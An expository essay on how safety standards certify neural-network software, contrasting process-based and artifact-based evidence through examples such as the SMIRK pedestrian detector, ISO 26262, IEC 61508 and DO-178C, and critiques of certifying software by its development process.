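# Process-based and artifact-based safety standards for neural networks

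## What a safety standard certifies and why neural networks pose a problem

A safety standard sets out what a product, or the organisation behind it, must satisfy before buyers and authorities treat the product as acceptably safe. Engineers follow such standards when they make water pipes, aircraft software, pacemakers and car brakes. Some standards cover how the maker works, such as which reviews engineers hold, which records they keep and who signs off the result. Others cover the product itself, such as the pressure a pipe withstands or the distance a car needs to stop. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes the official definition, which includes both kinds: a standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for activities or their results".

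Neural networks make it hard to choose between certifying activities and certifying results. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than, as in an ordinary program, from instructions an engineer wrote. Both the engineer's work and the finished program are therefore hard to check with the usual methods.

### Audits, certificates and regulators

A standard has no effect until someone checks a particular product or company against it. This check is called conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines its terms. The object being assessed may be a product, a process, a data set, a design or a whole organisation. In a test, a laboratory follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the object. In an inspection, someone examines the object and decides whether it conforms, using professional judgement if necessary. In an audit,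 an auditor gathers information about the object and evaluates how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The maker, a customer or an independent third party can do the checking.

A certificate is the third party's formal statement that the object meets the requirements. The body that wrote the standard usually has no part in certification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, does not issue certificates, so companies get them from outside certification bodies. ANSI's *It's Crystal Clear* (2010) explains that national accreditation bodies approve these certification bodies as competent.

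None of these bodies need be part of a government. A regulator is: it is a public authority with legal power over what companies may sell or operate. Some regulators write product requirements themselves, and some mostly examine the maker's own safety work. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, describe the British aviation regulator doing the latter for air traffic control. It approves a large organisation's safety management system and then audits how the organisation runs it. Smaller organisations submit their assurance cases directly. (An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a stated use.)

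### What the assessor examines, and how the demand is worded

Process evidence shows that people carried out prescribed development or management activities. For example, a certification body audits a company's management system against ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, and issues a certificate if the system conforms. A certified bakery has shown an auditor how it controls its recipes and handles complaints, but certification does not require the auditor to taste the bread.

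Artifact evidence consists of measured or inspected properties of the finished product. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, the standard specifies a pressure that the pipe must withstand and a method for testing whether a sample withstands it. The manufacturer may choose any material and manufacturing process.

A maker meets a process-based standard with process evidence and an artifact-based standard ("product-based" in older literature) with artifact evidence. Many assessments need both kinds of evidence. Penny and colleagues separate direct evidence, such as measurements of the artifact, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is credible. For example, a pressure reading is weak evidence unless someone calibrated the gauge, and the calibration log is process evidence.

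People often confuse this distinction with the one between prescriptive and goal-based wording. A prescriptive requirement specifies a technique, while a goal-based requirement states a goal and leaves the maker to argue that the product or the work meets it. Penny and colleagues give the example of a cliff, where a prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high along the edge and a goal-based rule would require that people be kept from falling over, by whatever means.

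Both prescriptive and goal-based standards can address either the process or the product. A standard that requires water pipe to be copper of a given gauge and diameter is prescriptive, but it concerns the product. *Objective vs. Prescriptive Standards for Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* (Joyce, 2011) makes the same point with two software standards. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 restricts particular programming constructs, such as recursion and pointers. The aviation standard DO-178B asks for confirmation that the software is properly partitioned, meaning that a fault in one part cannot corrupt another. Both demands concern the product and address the same worry, but only the first dictates the means. Process demands vary in the same way. A standard could order a review meeting for every document, or it could ask the developer to show that its reviews, whatever their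 form, would catch dangerous errors.

The wording matters most where technology changes quickly. Prescriptions record best practice at the time a committee wrote them, and Penny and colleagues argue that they can keep firms from adopting better practice. They also shift responsibility: a firm that has installed the rail has done its legal duty even if people still fall, and the blame passes to whoever wrote the rule. Joyce imagines an assessor rejecting an engineer's mathematical proof of partitioning because the standard lists something else. Goals, however, leave room for ignorance, abuse and confirmation bias, and a small supplier far down the chain may lack the experience to use them well. Joyce still prefers goals for all but very simple software. A building code can prescribe a retaining wall in enough detail that an inspector needs little judgement, but Joyce doubts that anyone could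 do this for software. If Joyce is right, a committee that wants to keep judgement out of software certification will tend to prescribe activities instead, which is probably why the two distinctions so often look like the same one.

### A pedestrian detector and how it learns

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Under the rule, a car must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and brake for them at speeds up to 45 miles per hour (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). This is an artifact-based standard because the car has to avoid collisions in a series of test scenarios, whatever software it contains.

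Almost all new light vehicles in the US have some form of automatic braking, according to NHTSA's November 2026 release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. But in preliminary tests on 2025 models, the systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency has proposed moving the mandate's main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

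*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open system of this kind whose code, data and safety case are public. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues, who built it, warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, is deliberately small: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which looks for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check for absurd detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. Borg and colleagues worry about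 two errors. The system may miss a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It may also brake hard for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone, which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract.

The detecting network receives an image as a grid of numbers. It multiplies these numbers by other numbers, its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a box around each possible pedestrian and a confidence score. SMIRK's network has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights, stored in a file of roughly 14 megabytes.

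A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on images for which the right answer is known and computes a number, the loss, that measures how wrong the output was. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Each step replaces a weight $w$ with $w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For SMIRK, the program took eight images at a time and went through the training set ten times.

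The engineers made many decisions, but they did not write the rule by which the network tells a person from a cone. They took an existing network design, generated the images and set the confidence score above which a detection counts at 0.448, which kept false detections on their development data to about one per thousand images. They also decided who appeared in the images: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in something between the two. They kept a child and a construction worker back for testing.

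### The missing specification

A specification states what a system must do for every relevant input, so that someone can check the system against it. "Detect any obstacle within ten metres" is close enough to complete that engineers can program it with ordinary sensors and signal processing. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) take up an earlier argument by Spanfelner and others and ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be.

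Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to define "pedestrian". Their first rule is that an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This rule misses people who use wheelchairs, have lost an arm, or have their head hidden behind a signpost. A second rule is that nothing eight feet tall or more is a pedestrian, which excludes lampposts but not dogs. The 2017 paper had set the limit at nine feet. The first rule is also hard to implement, because a program that receives pixels would need definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian".

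SMIRK's own requirements have the same gap. One requires the system to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than four seconds away, but does not define "pedestrian". Another narrows the task to upright people, which excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road. In practice, a pedestrian was any of eight animated figures from the simulator's catalogue. In a real car's training data, the people who label the images decide what counts as a pedestrian in each one.

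Salay and Czarnecki argue that the labelled images cannot serve as the specification, and their argument seems decisive. A specification covers every input, including those nobody has recorded, while a training set covers only the examples it contains. Nothing guarantees that those examples are representative, and dangerous situations tend to be rare. Engineers can, however, write a partial specification, a constraint that holds for all inputs without settling the answer for each. The height limit is one example. Another is that a pedestrian must still be classified as a pedestrian when the whole picture is shifted one pixel to the right.

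### Opacity

Opacity means that a person reading a trained network's weights cannot tell what it will do or why. Anyone can download the file for SMIRK's network, but it contains millions of decimal numbers, none labeled with what it represents. Salay and colleagues contrast this with a Bayesian network for forecasting the weather, which is also a learned model. Its parts represent things like temperature and type of precipitation, so a meteorologist can follow its reasoning and object to it. Reviewers of ordinary software similarly read a program line by line to find bad logic, but a neural network has no lines of logic for them to read.

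Either difficulty can occur without the other. A programmer who writes rules for detecting pedestrians by hand has no full specification, but any colleague can read the code. Salay and Czarnecki add that the colleague could spot mistakes even without a full specification, since everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. Conversely, if engineers trained a network to multiply two whole numbers, arithmetic would fully specify the task, but the network's weights would still be unreadable.

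Salay and Czarnecki also estimated the effect of each difficulty separately. They took the software-checking methods in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly or failing safely), and judged which ones an engineer could still use, giving double weight to the most strongly recommended. With readable software but no specification, about half of the testing methods and half of the verification methods (review and analysis) remained usable. With a specification but unreadable software, 97 per cent of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. These are two people's judgements about a list drawn up for conventional code, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The pattern is more robust. Unreadable software mainly prevents review and analysis, while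 a missing specification hinders testing as well, because a tester has to know the right answer.

### What there is to examine

An assessor who must decide about a pedestrian detector can look in seven places.

| Object | What it amounts to in SMIRK, from Borg and colleagues | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Division of work: one company led the training, and engineers from another, who took no part in it, led the testing | Process |
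| Development records | Hazard analysis, reports of two formal document inspections, a log of how the team trained the model | Process |
| Training data | Simulated images with a labelled box around each pedestrian | Between the two |
| The model's behaviour | Detection results on figures absent from the training images | Artifact |
| The weights | A file of about 14 megabytes | Artifact |
| The surrounding system | Radar, camera, anomaly detector, hand-written rules and brakes, running together in 38 scripted scenarios | Artifact |
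| The record in use | None, since SMIRK has never left the simulator | Artifact |

A standard can focus on any one of these. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so it belongs in the first row.

Training data fits neither category well. An assessor can measure it, for instance by counting the children it shows or by checking SMIRK's requirement that no bounding box be more than 10 per cent too large. But the data never goes into the car. Good data, like a good review, is a reason to expect a good model, but the assessor still has to examine the model.

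The model and the surrounding system need separate examination because their errors differ. Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box that falls short counts as a false detection, even when it sits on a real pedestrian and braking would be the right response. Conversely, citing earlier research, they warn that many safety violations do not show up at the level of the model.

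The safety case follows a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 items of evidence. One is the trained model. The others are descriptions, requirements, data sets, logs, test results and written arguments, so most of the items an assessor receives are information about the model.

All of the evidence has to concern the same version of the product. Penny and colleagues make this a formal objective, requiring a developer to tie evidence from development to the software it delivers before that evidence can support any claim. Neural networks make this harder. Salay and colleagues point out that training twice on identical data can produce different networks, and that changing the data can produce one with a quite different internal structure, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A manufacturer that retrains its detector to fix one fault therefore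 has a new network to assess, and its old test results are for the previous one.

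## How functional safety standards certify software through its development

Before neural networks reached the road, carmakers already used ISO 26262 to judge the safety of electronics and software. It adapts the general industrial standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles. ISO published the first edition in 2011 and the current one in 2018, and Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028 as the target for a third. Part 6 covers software. The standard's process starts with a list of hazards and ends with tests of the finished software, and an automatic braking system like SMIRK is a convenient example of how it works.

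### From a hazard to an ASIL

Before anyone writes code, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they list the ways a malfunction of the system could hurt someone. For example, a car with automatic braking could brake hard for no reason while another car follows close behind.

The word "malfunction" limits the scope of Part 6, which excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system works when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018). Braking because of a corrupted memory cell is a malfunction, but braking for a traffic cone because the network never learned to tell cones from people is arguably a limit of performance, which falls under a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Salay and Czarnecki, writing while SOTIF was still a draft, found that it dealt with such limits in hazard analysis and vehicle testing but had no rules for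 developing the software, so anyone looking for such rules still had to start from Part 6.

The engineers then rate each hazard in each driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from 0 to 3. Exposure, the likelihood of being in that situation, runs from 0 to 4. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, and a high rating means the driver and others nearby have little chance of avoiding the harm.

Suppose the team gives the unwanted braking a severity of 3, because a collision from behind at speed can kill, and a controllability of 3, because the driver cannot counteract the braking in time. If the team judges that close following has a medium probability, exposure is 3 and the standard's lookup table gives ASIL C. If it judges the probability to be high, exposure is 4 and the result is ASIL D, the strictest level. As long as no rating is zero, the result depends only on the sum of the three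 ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

These ratings determine the ASIL, but they can rest on weak evidence. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), which compares six standards for NHTSA, considers a driver who leaves the motorway on a tight ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar may not work properly on the bend, so the car may hit the one ahead. Severity is 3, but exposure is only 2, and the standard's own examples suggest a controllability of 0 or 1 when a driver-assistance system is unavailable. The result is QM, so a potentially fatal hazard would need no special safety work in that situation. The final ASIL could still be higher, because it has to reflect the worst driving situation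 the team considers. But Van Eikema Hommes found no clear evidence behind the controllability rating. A team usually rates a hazard before it has designed the warnings and controls that will affect how drivers react, and experts who lack statistics have to guess. For such cases, Van Eikema Hommes recommends using severity alone.

### Down the V-model and back up

For each hazard the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard when nothing is in its path". The goal takes the hazard's ASIL, and the requirements that engineers derive from the goal inherit it. (They can sometimes lower the level of an individual requirement by dividing the job between redundant parts.)

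Engineers then refine the goal in stages. A functional requirement might be that the car brakes only when the radar and the camera agree. Technical requirements would specify which computer compares the two, how fast, and what happens if the camera signal drops out. A software requirement might be that the routine calculating the time to collision must never request braking for an object that is not getting closer. The team then designs the software's architecture, followed by its individual units, before writing the code.

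Engineers draw this sequence as the left arm of a V. At each stage they review and analyse the new document or code against the one before. The right arm goes back up through tests of single units, then of units joined together, and then of the complete software on its intended hardware. The routine for time to collision divides distance by closing speed, so a code reviewer should ask what happens when the closing speed is zero, and a unit test then supplies that value. An integration test could reveal that the radar module outputs distance in feet while the routine needs metres, a mistake that testing either unit alone would not expose.

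By the end of development, a reader should be able to trace any safety-related piece of code back to a hazard. The developers record these links, with the results of reviews and tests, in a safety case. Salay and Czarnecki describe it as an argument that the team followed the lifecycle steps "with adequate rigor", which is narrower than an argument that the car is safe. Van Eikema Hommes warns that calling both arguments a "safety case" invites confusion. The standard also requires reviewers who are independent of the developers. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that companies can easily find them, because a truly independent reviewer may know too little about the design to notice what is missing.

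All this checking compares the software with its requirements, so it can show that the software is correct without showing that it is safe. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on whether software safety standards work, Graydon and Holloway give the example of electronic stability control. ISO 26262 governs how a manufacturer develops this system, but the decision whether to include it in the car at all might matter more for safety. Requirements can also be wrong or missing. Van Eikema Hommes cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's claim that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. For example, if nobody wrote a requirement about stationary objects, the code can pass every test and still brake unnecessarily for a parked car.

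### How a method table turns the level into work

Part 6 contains tables of methods, with a rating for each method at each ASIL. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and an "o" means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against. A white paper from Synopsys, which sells code-checking tools, reproduces the 2018 table for checking software units. These are some of its rows:

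| Method | What engineers do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | The author leads colleagues through the code | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | Reviewers examine the code formally | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | A tool searches the code for defects without running it | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Control flow analysis | Engineers or a tool trace the possible orders of execution | + | + | ++ | ++ |
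| Formal verification | Engineers prove mathematically that the code has a property | o | o | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | Engineers run the code and compare the result with the requirement | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | Engineers introduce faults on purpose and watch the response | + | + | + | ++ |
| Resource usage evaluation | Engineers measure the memory and processor time the code uses | + | + | + | ++ |

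Walk-throughs are no longer recommended at higher levels because inspection, a stricter kind of review, replaces them. If the braking hazard moves from ASIL C to ASIL D, fault injection and resource evaluation go from recommended to highly recommended. In a separate table on handling errors, so does independent parallel redundancy, in which two separate paths do the same job. A judgement about how often drivers follow closely can therefore lead developers to add a second processing path to the car.

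According to Graydon and Holloway, developers working to standards of this kind may usually satisfy the spirit of a requirement in any appropriate manner. In practice, the recommendations in the tables still have a strong influence, because a developer who departs from them has to explain why.

Some entries set a standard for the testing itself. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose one line of ordinary code makes the final braking decision, and the car brakes only if the network reports a pedestrian, the image resembles the training data, and the detection passes the hand-written checks. A single test in which all three conditions hold will run every statement. Branch coverage requires a second test, in which the car does not brake. The most demanding measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which tests must show that each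 condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which exactly one fails, a different one each time. Testing every combination would take eight.

ISO 26262 recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. Developers aim for 100 per cent on whichever coverage measure applies, but *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015), which describes a tool for generating the missing tests, points out that defensive code can be hard to reach. Such code handles situations that should never arise, so testers struggle to create those situations.

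### Failure rates for hardware, methods for software

Hardware developers do have numerical targets for random failures that would violate the safety goal. At ASIL D, the rate must be below $10^{-8}$ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours of operation. At ASIL C, the target is $10^{-7}$. Engineers can estimate these rates because chips and connectors wear out or break at irregular times, and a manufacturer can count the failures among many identical parts. If two circuits fail independently, each with a one in ten thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in a hundred million.

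Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning that they exist in every copy from the start and cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. A second copy of the program adds no protection because both copies fail together, so engineers should not multiply their failure probabilities as if they were independent. For this reason, a note in Part 6 suggests dissimilar software in each path of a parallel redundant design. The aviation standard DO-178C, as quoted by Van Eikema Hommes, states that developers cannot quantify the likelihood of software errors as they do for random hardware failures. The US military's system safety standard also avoids failure probabilities for software.

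One can still speak of a failure rate for software in a particular use, because the conditions that trigger a fault arise at irregular times. But that rate changes whenever the use changes, and testing would take impracticably long to confirm a rate as low as $10^{-8}$ per hour. The committees that wrote these standards required methods instead.

That choice rests on what Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle, the assumption that developers who work with adequate rigour can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The ASIL determines how much rigour is adequate. Some methods in the tables, such as coding rules, prevent faults. Reviews, analyses and tests find faults so that engineers can repair them, and fault-tolerant designs keep the remaining faults from causing harm. The principle does not require anyone to measure the error rate of the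 finished software.

A model by two safety consultants gives the idea some arithmetic. Guerra and Hinde, in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper on off-the-shelf devices for nuclear plants, treat each check as a barrier that stops a share of the faults reaching it. If stage $i$ of development introduces $R_i$ faults per thousand lines of code, and check $j$ catches a fraction $D_{ji}$ of those still present, the number left at the end is

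$$N = \sum_i R_i \prod_{j \ge i} (1 - D_{ji}).$$

In an invented example, programmers introduce ten coding faults per thousand lines. Inspection catches 60 per cent of them, unit tests catch 70 per cent of the rest, and integration tests catch half of what remains, leaving $10 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ faults per thousand lines. One more check that catches half of those would leave 0.3. On this picture, a higher ASIL lowers the risk by adding barriers or making them more effective.

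ISO 26262 gives no values for $R$ or $D$, so nobody can calculate from its tables how many faults a compliant project leaves behind. The model's multiplication is also optimistic if some faults are hard for every check to find, because a fault that a reviewer misses may be the kind that a tester also misses.

### IEC 61508 and DO-178C

IEC 61508 has the same division between numbers and methods. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that works continuously or is often called on, SIL 1 allows between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, and SIL 4 allows between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$. These targets apply to the whole function, which usually includes software. The software must also reach a grade called systematic capability, which developers achieve by applying techniques from graded tables much like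 those in Part 6.

Guerra and Hinde see a contradiction here. IEC 61508 rejects quantified reliability for software, but an hourly target for a function that depends on software implies a limit on how often the software may fail. The coming third edition may make the two scales harder to confuse. Voting on its software part closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's list of changes (2026) includes a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its software achieves. However, this distinction will not link the grade to a failure rate.

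In aviation, DO-178C sets no numerical failure target for software. The software level depends only on the severity of a failure's consequences, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). The letters run the opposite way from ISO 26262, where A is the mildest level. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E, and some objectives require checking by someone other than the developer. The required structural coverage also increases with severity. Level C requires tests that reach every statement, Level B adds every decision outcome, and Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

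| | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, mildest first | ASIL A to D | SIL 1 to 4 | Level E to A |
| What determines the level | Severity, exposure and controllability | How much risk the safety function has to remove | Severity |
| Numerical failure target | For random hardware failures | For the whole safety function | None for software |
| What software developers receive | Tables of recommended methods | Tables of recommended techniques | Objectives to satisfy |

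DO-178C sets objectives, such as that the high-level requirements satisfy the system's requirements, but leaves the method open. Van Eikema Hommes warns that the safety achieved may therefore vary with the skill of whoever applies the standard. Aviation has a regulator to limit that variation. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that airborne software meets its rules. It approves software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or propeller. For cars, ISO 26262 is voluntary, and US law lets carmakers certify their own compliance with the federal safety standards.

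### Product evidence inside process standards

All this can sound like certification by paperwork, with an assessor who ticks off meetings and never looks at the software. Some companies do treat it that way: HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by an automotive engineering firm, reports "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262. As a description of what the standard contains, though, it is wrong. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in the 2011 edition of Part 6, in sixteen categories. Regrouping those categories by what each method is about gives this:

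| What the methods concern | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running the software | 13 | Requirements-based tests, fault injection, tests in a vehicle |
| Choosing test cases and measuring coverage | 13 | Boundary values, MC/DC |
| Reviewing or analysing the design and code | 15 | Inspection, static code analysis |
| Properties the design or code must have | 25 | No recursion, limited use of pointers, low complexity |
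| Features that detect or handle errors | 10 | Graceful degradation, parallel redundancy |
| Notations for writing down the design | 7 | Informal, semi-formal and formal notations |

Only the notations have little directly to do with the product. An outsider could check the rule against recursion by reading the finished code, without knowing anything about the company that wrote it. The thirteen methods for running the software clearly produce artifact evidence. The coverage measures are closer to what Penny and colleagues call backing evidence, because they show how thorough the tests were, not whether the software is good. ISO itself says that some requirements are meant to build safety into the product and others to demonstrate the organisation's capability.

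These standards are still process-based, because the certificate is justified by how the software was developed. Part 6 sets no limit on how many faults may remain in the software or how often it may fail. A requirements-based test shows that the code gave the right answer for the inputs tested. For all other inputs, the assessor relies on the safety assurance principle, the belief that a team that specified, reviewed, analysed and tested the software this carefully has probably left few dangerous faults.

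Good results on the test track are enough under NHTSA's braking rule, but under ISO 26262 they could not normally make up for skipped reviews. (The main exception is an existing component with a long service history, for which the standard accepts a "proven in use" argument.)

DO-178C has the same structure. Graydon and Holloway observe that none of its objectives directly measures how the software contributes to safety, or even whether the software is correct. Each objective concerns something an assessor can confirm, such as a completed review of the requirements or a level of test coverage. Joyce calls the evidence from process-focused standards "circumstantial". The term fairly describes an assessor's inference from tested cases to untested ones, but the tests are direct evidence about the cases they cover.

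## Whether a good process shows that the product is good

The safety assurance principle had critics before anyone tried to apply it to neural networks. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, compare certifying software by its process to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. Their argument relies on the example of a baby walker.

### Baby walkers and pacemakers

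Wassyng and colleagues doubt that any regulator would be content to certify baby walkers the way regulators certify software. The manufacturer would submit its requirements, design, review records, list of materials, test plan and own test results, and officials would judge whether the work looked sound. Instead, regulators publish tests written specifically for baby walkers and run those tests themselves. One test in the US standard measures the force that tips over a walker stopped against an obstacle, and another imitates a child leaning over the side. Yet regulators approve pacemaker software under generic standards for software development. Wassyng and colleagues complain that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a good development process but never explained which properties of the evidence the agency would measure, or how.

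They object that a process guarantee is "a statistical one over all products". Suppose that 90 of every 100 pacemaker programs are acceptably safe when developers work as they please, and 99 are when developers follow the standard. The standard then makes pacemakers much safer across the industry, but a patient with a certified pacemaker still cannot tell whether its program is one of the 99.

This limit is real, though the murder trial example exaggerates it. Evidence about the process is still useful when the product is also tested. If a test catches half of the unsafe programs and passes all the safe ones, a program that passes has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being unsafe if its developers followed the standard, and about 5 per cent if they did not. For neural networks, the real figures are hard to find. To know that 99 in 100 compliant products are safe, someone has to have tracked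 many earlier products of the same kind, made in the same way, and few such records exist because the methods change every year or two.

Wassyng and colleagues admit that process is much easier to evaluate. Engineers have not agreed on which measurements of a program matter, or on whether any of them would reveal how dependable it is. Software also lacks continuity. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, engineers can assume that it holds fifteen, but a program can handle the values 10 and 20 correctly and crash at 15. Even a huge number of tests therefore leaves gaps, and certifiers turned to process evidence in the hope of filling them. (A neural network's scores do change gradually as the pixels change. But they can change steeply, and a cut-off like SMIRK's turns a tiny difference in score into a decision to brake or not.)

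Product tests can also miss hazards. The two tipping tests do not show whether a walker will fall down an unprotected flight of stairs, and the committee behind the US standard later added tests with a moving walker. Canada eventually banned baby walkers because its health department concluded that they probably did not work and that even a well-made one might not be safe. Wassyng and colleagues give the product standard some credit for the ban, because officials who knew that the walkers met their stated requirements could tell that the problem was the idea of a baby walker.

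Wassyng and colleagues want certifiers to demand an agreed set of documents from development, such as requirements, designs and test reports, and to judge those documents and the program itself, whatever process the company actually followed. Their best example is the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, which had the first software-controlled shutdown system in Canada. In 1988, on the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, the regulator demanded mathematical proofs that the code met its requirements. The operator delivered more than twenty large binders of proofs and got its licence, but the regulator also ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. For the redesign, engineers wrote the required behaviour as mathematical functions, and verifiers used a proof tool to check the design against them.

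Darlington shows that a regulator can certify demanding software by examining the product. But the proofs checked the code against a mathematical specification, and nobody can write such a specification for what counts as a pedestrian.

### The inductive gap

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) states the objection in terms of failure rates. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a software failure rate of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ per hour. The target for aircraft software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe is $10^{-9}$ per hour, which is at least 100,000 times lower than testing can demonstrate. The standards accept process evidence instead, and Habli and colleagues call the difference between what that evidence shows and the required failure rate an "inductive gap".

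Habli and colleagues argue that the standards link processes to failure rates by switching from one kind of uncertainty to another. A failure rate describes how often the function will fail by chance, while compliance with a process affects how confident the assessor can be, given what they know. A developer may have good reason to be more confident after an extra round of reviews, but the standards don't justify the claim that this much confidence corresponds to one failure in a billion hours. Habli and colleagues quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who pointed out that IEC 61508 relies on value judgements to match processes to integrity levels.

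Habli and colleagues still value process evidence as backing for test results and proofs. They propose writing down the missing argument about the product in an assurance case.

The gap between a good process and a good product is wider for a neural network. Reviewers can't read its weights the way they read code, so the conclusion that it is safe depends more on the general claim that careful teams produce safe systems, which has to be tested empirically.

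### What researchers have measured

In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) looked for evidence that software engineering standards are effective, meaning that using them properly improves the quality of the software cost-effectively. They came across more than 250 standards, searched the literature and carried out a few studies of individual companies' standards, but found no evidence that any existing standard was effective. They were more worried that the standards were written in a way that made their effectiveness impossible to determine. One reason is probably that many requirements were too vague for an assessor to decide objectively whether a project had met them, which makes it hard to compare projects that complied with those that did not.

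A lack of evidence does not show that the standards fail, and the review dates from when IEC 61508 was still a draft. Fenton and Neil also named manufacturing as a setting where process standards do work. When a car factory makes identical parts, controlling the process can largely replace inspecting each part. Writing software is different because every program is a new design. Training a network falls somewhere in between. A company can repeat the same training process, as a factory can, but the resulting networks may differ, and the company must first establish that any of them is good.

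Sixteen years later, a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators took up the same question, and Graydon and Holloway concluded that little was known about whether software safety standards work. They call reliance on such standards an unplanned experiment. Careful developers may be the cause of both compliance and safety in aviation, which defenders usually cite for its strict software standards and excellent safety record. Several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety either, since accidents are rare and assessors differ in strictness. And a standard that worked for older aircraft might work less well for systems with more complex software or more autonomy, which would include most systems that rely on neural networks.

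Part of the difficulty is that a standard can work in several ways. It might limit the uncertainty about whether a product is safe, prevent particular known mistakes, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. A process-based standard for neural networks could plausibly do the last two even if compliance proved little about any one network. But an assessor who has to approve a specific pedestrian detector needs a standard that limits the uncertainty about whether that detector is safe.

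If the stricter processes are worth their cost, software developed to SIL 4 should contain fewer dangerous faults than software developed to SIL 2. Habli and colleagues report that John McDermid of the University of York looked at the evidence in 2001 and found that it did not support this assumption, though he warned that the assessment was not conclusive. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write that data are scarce because investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and failures at the highest levels should be too rare to count. At the 2014 workshop, McDermid was still proposing a study to compare the levels. The Common Criteria, a similar standard for computer security, has seven levels of assurance. Graydon and Holloway note that critics say it has had little visible effect on the number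 of known vulnerabilities.

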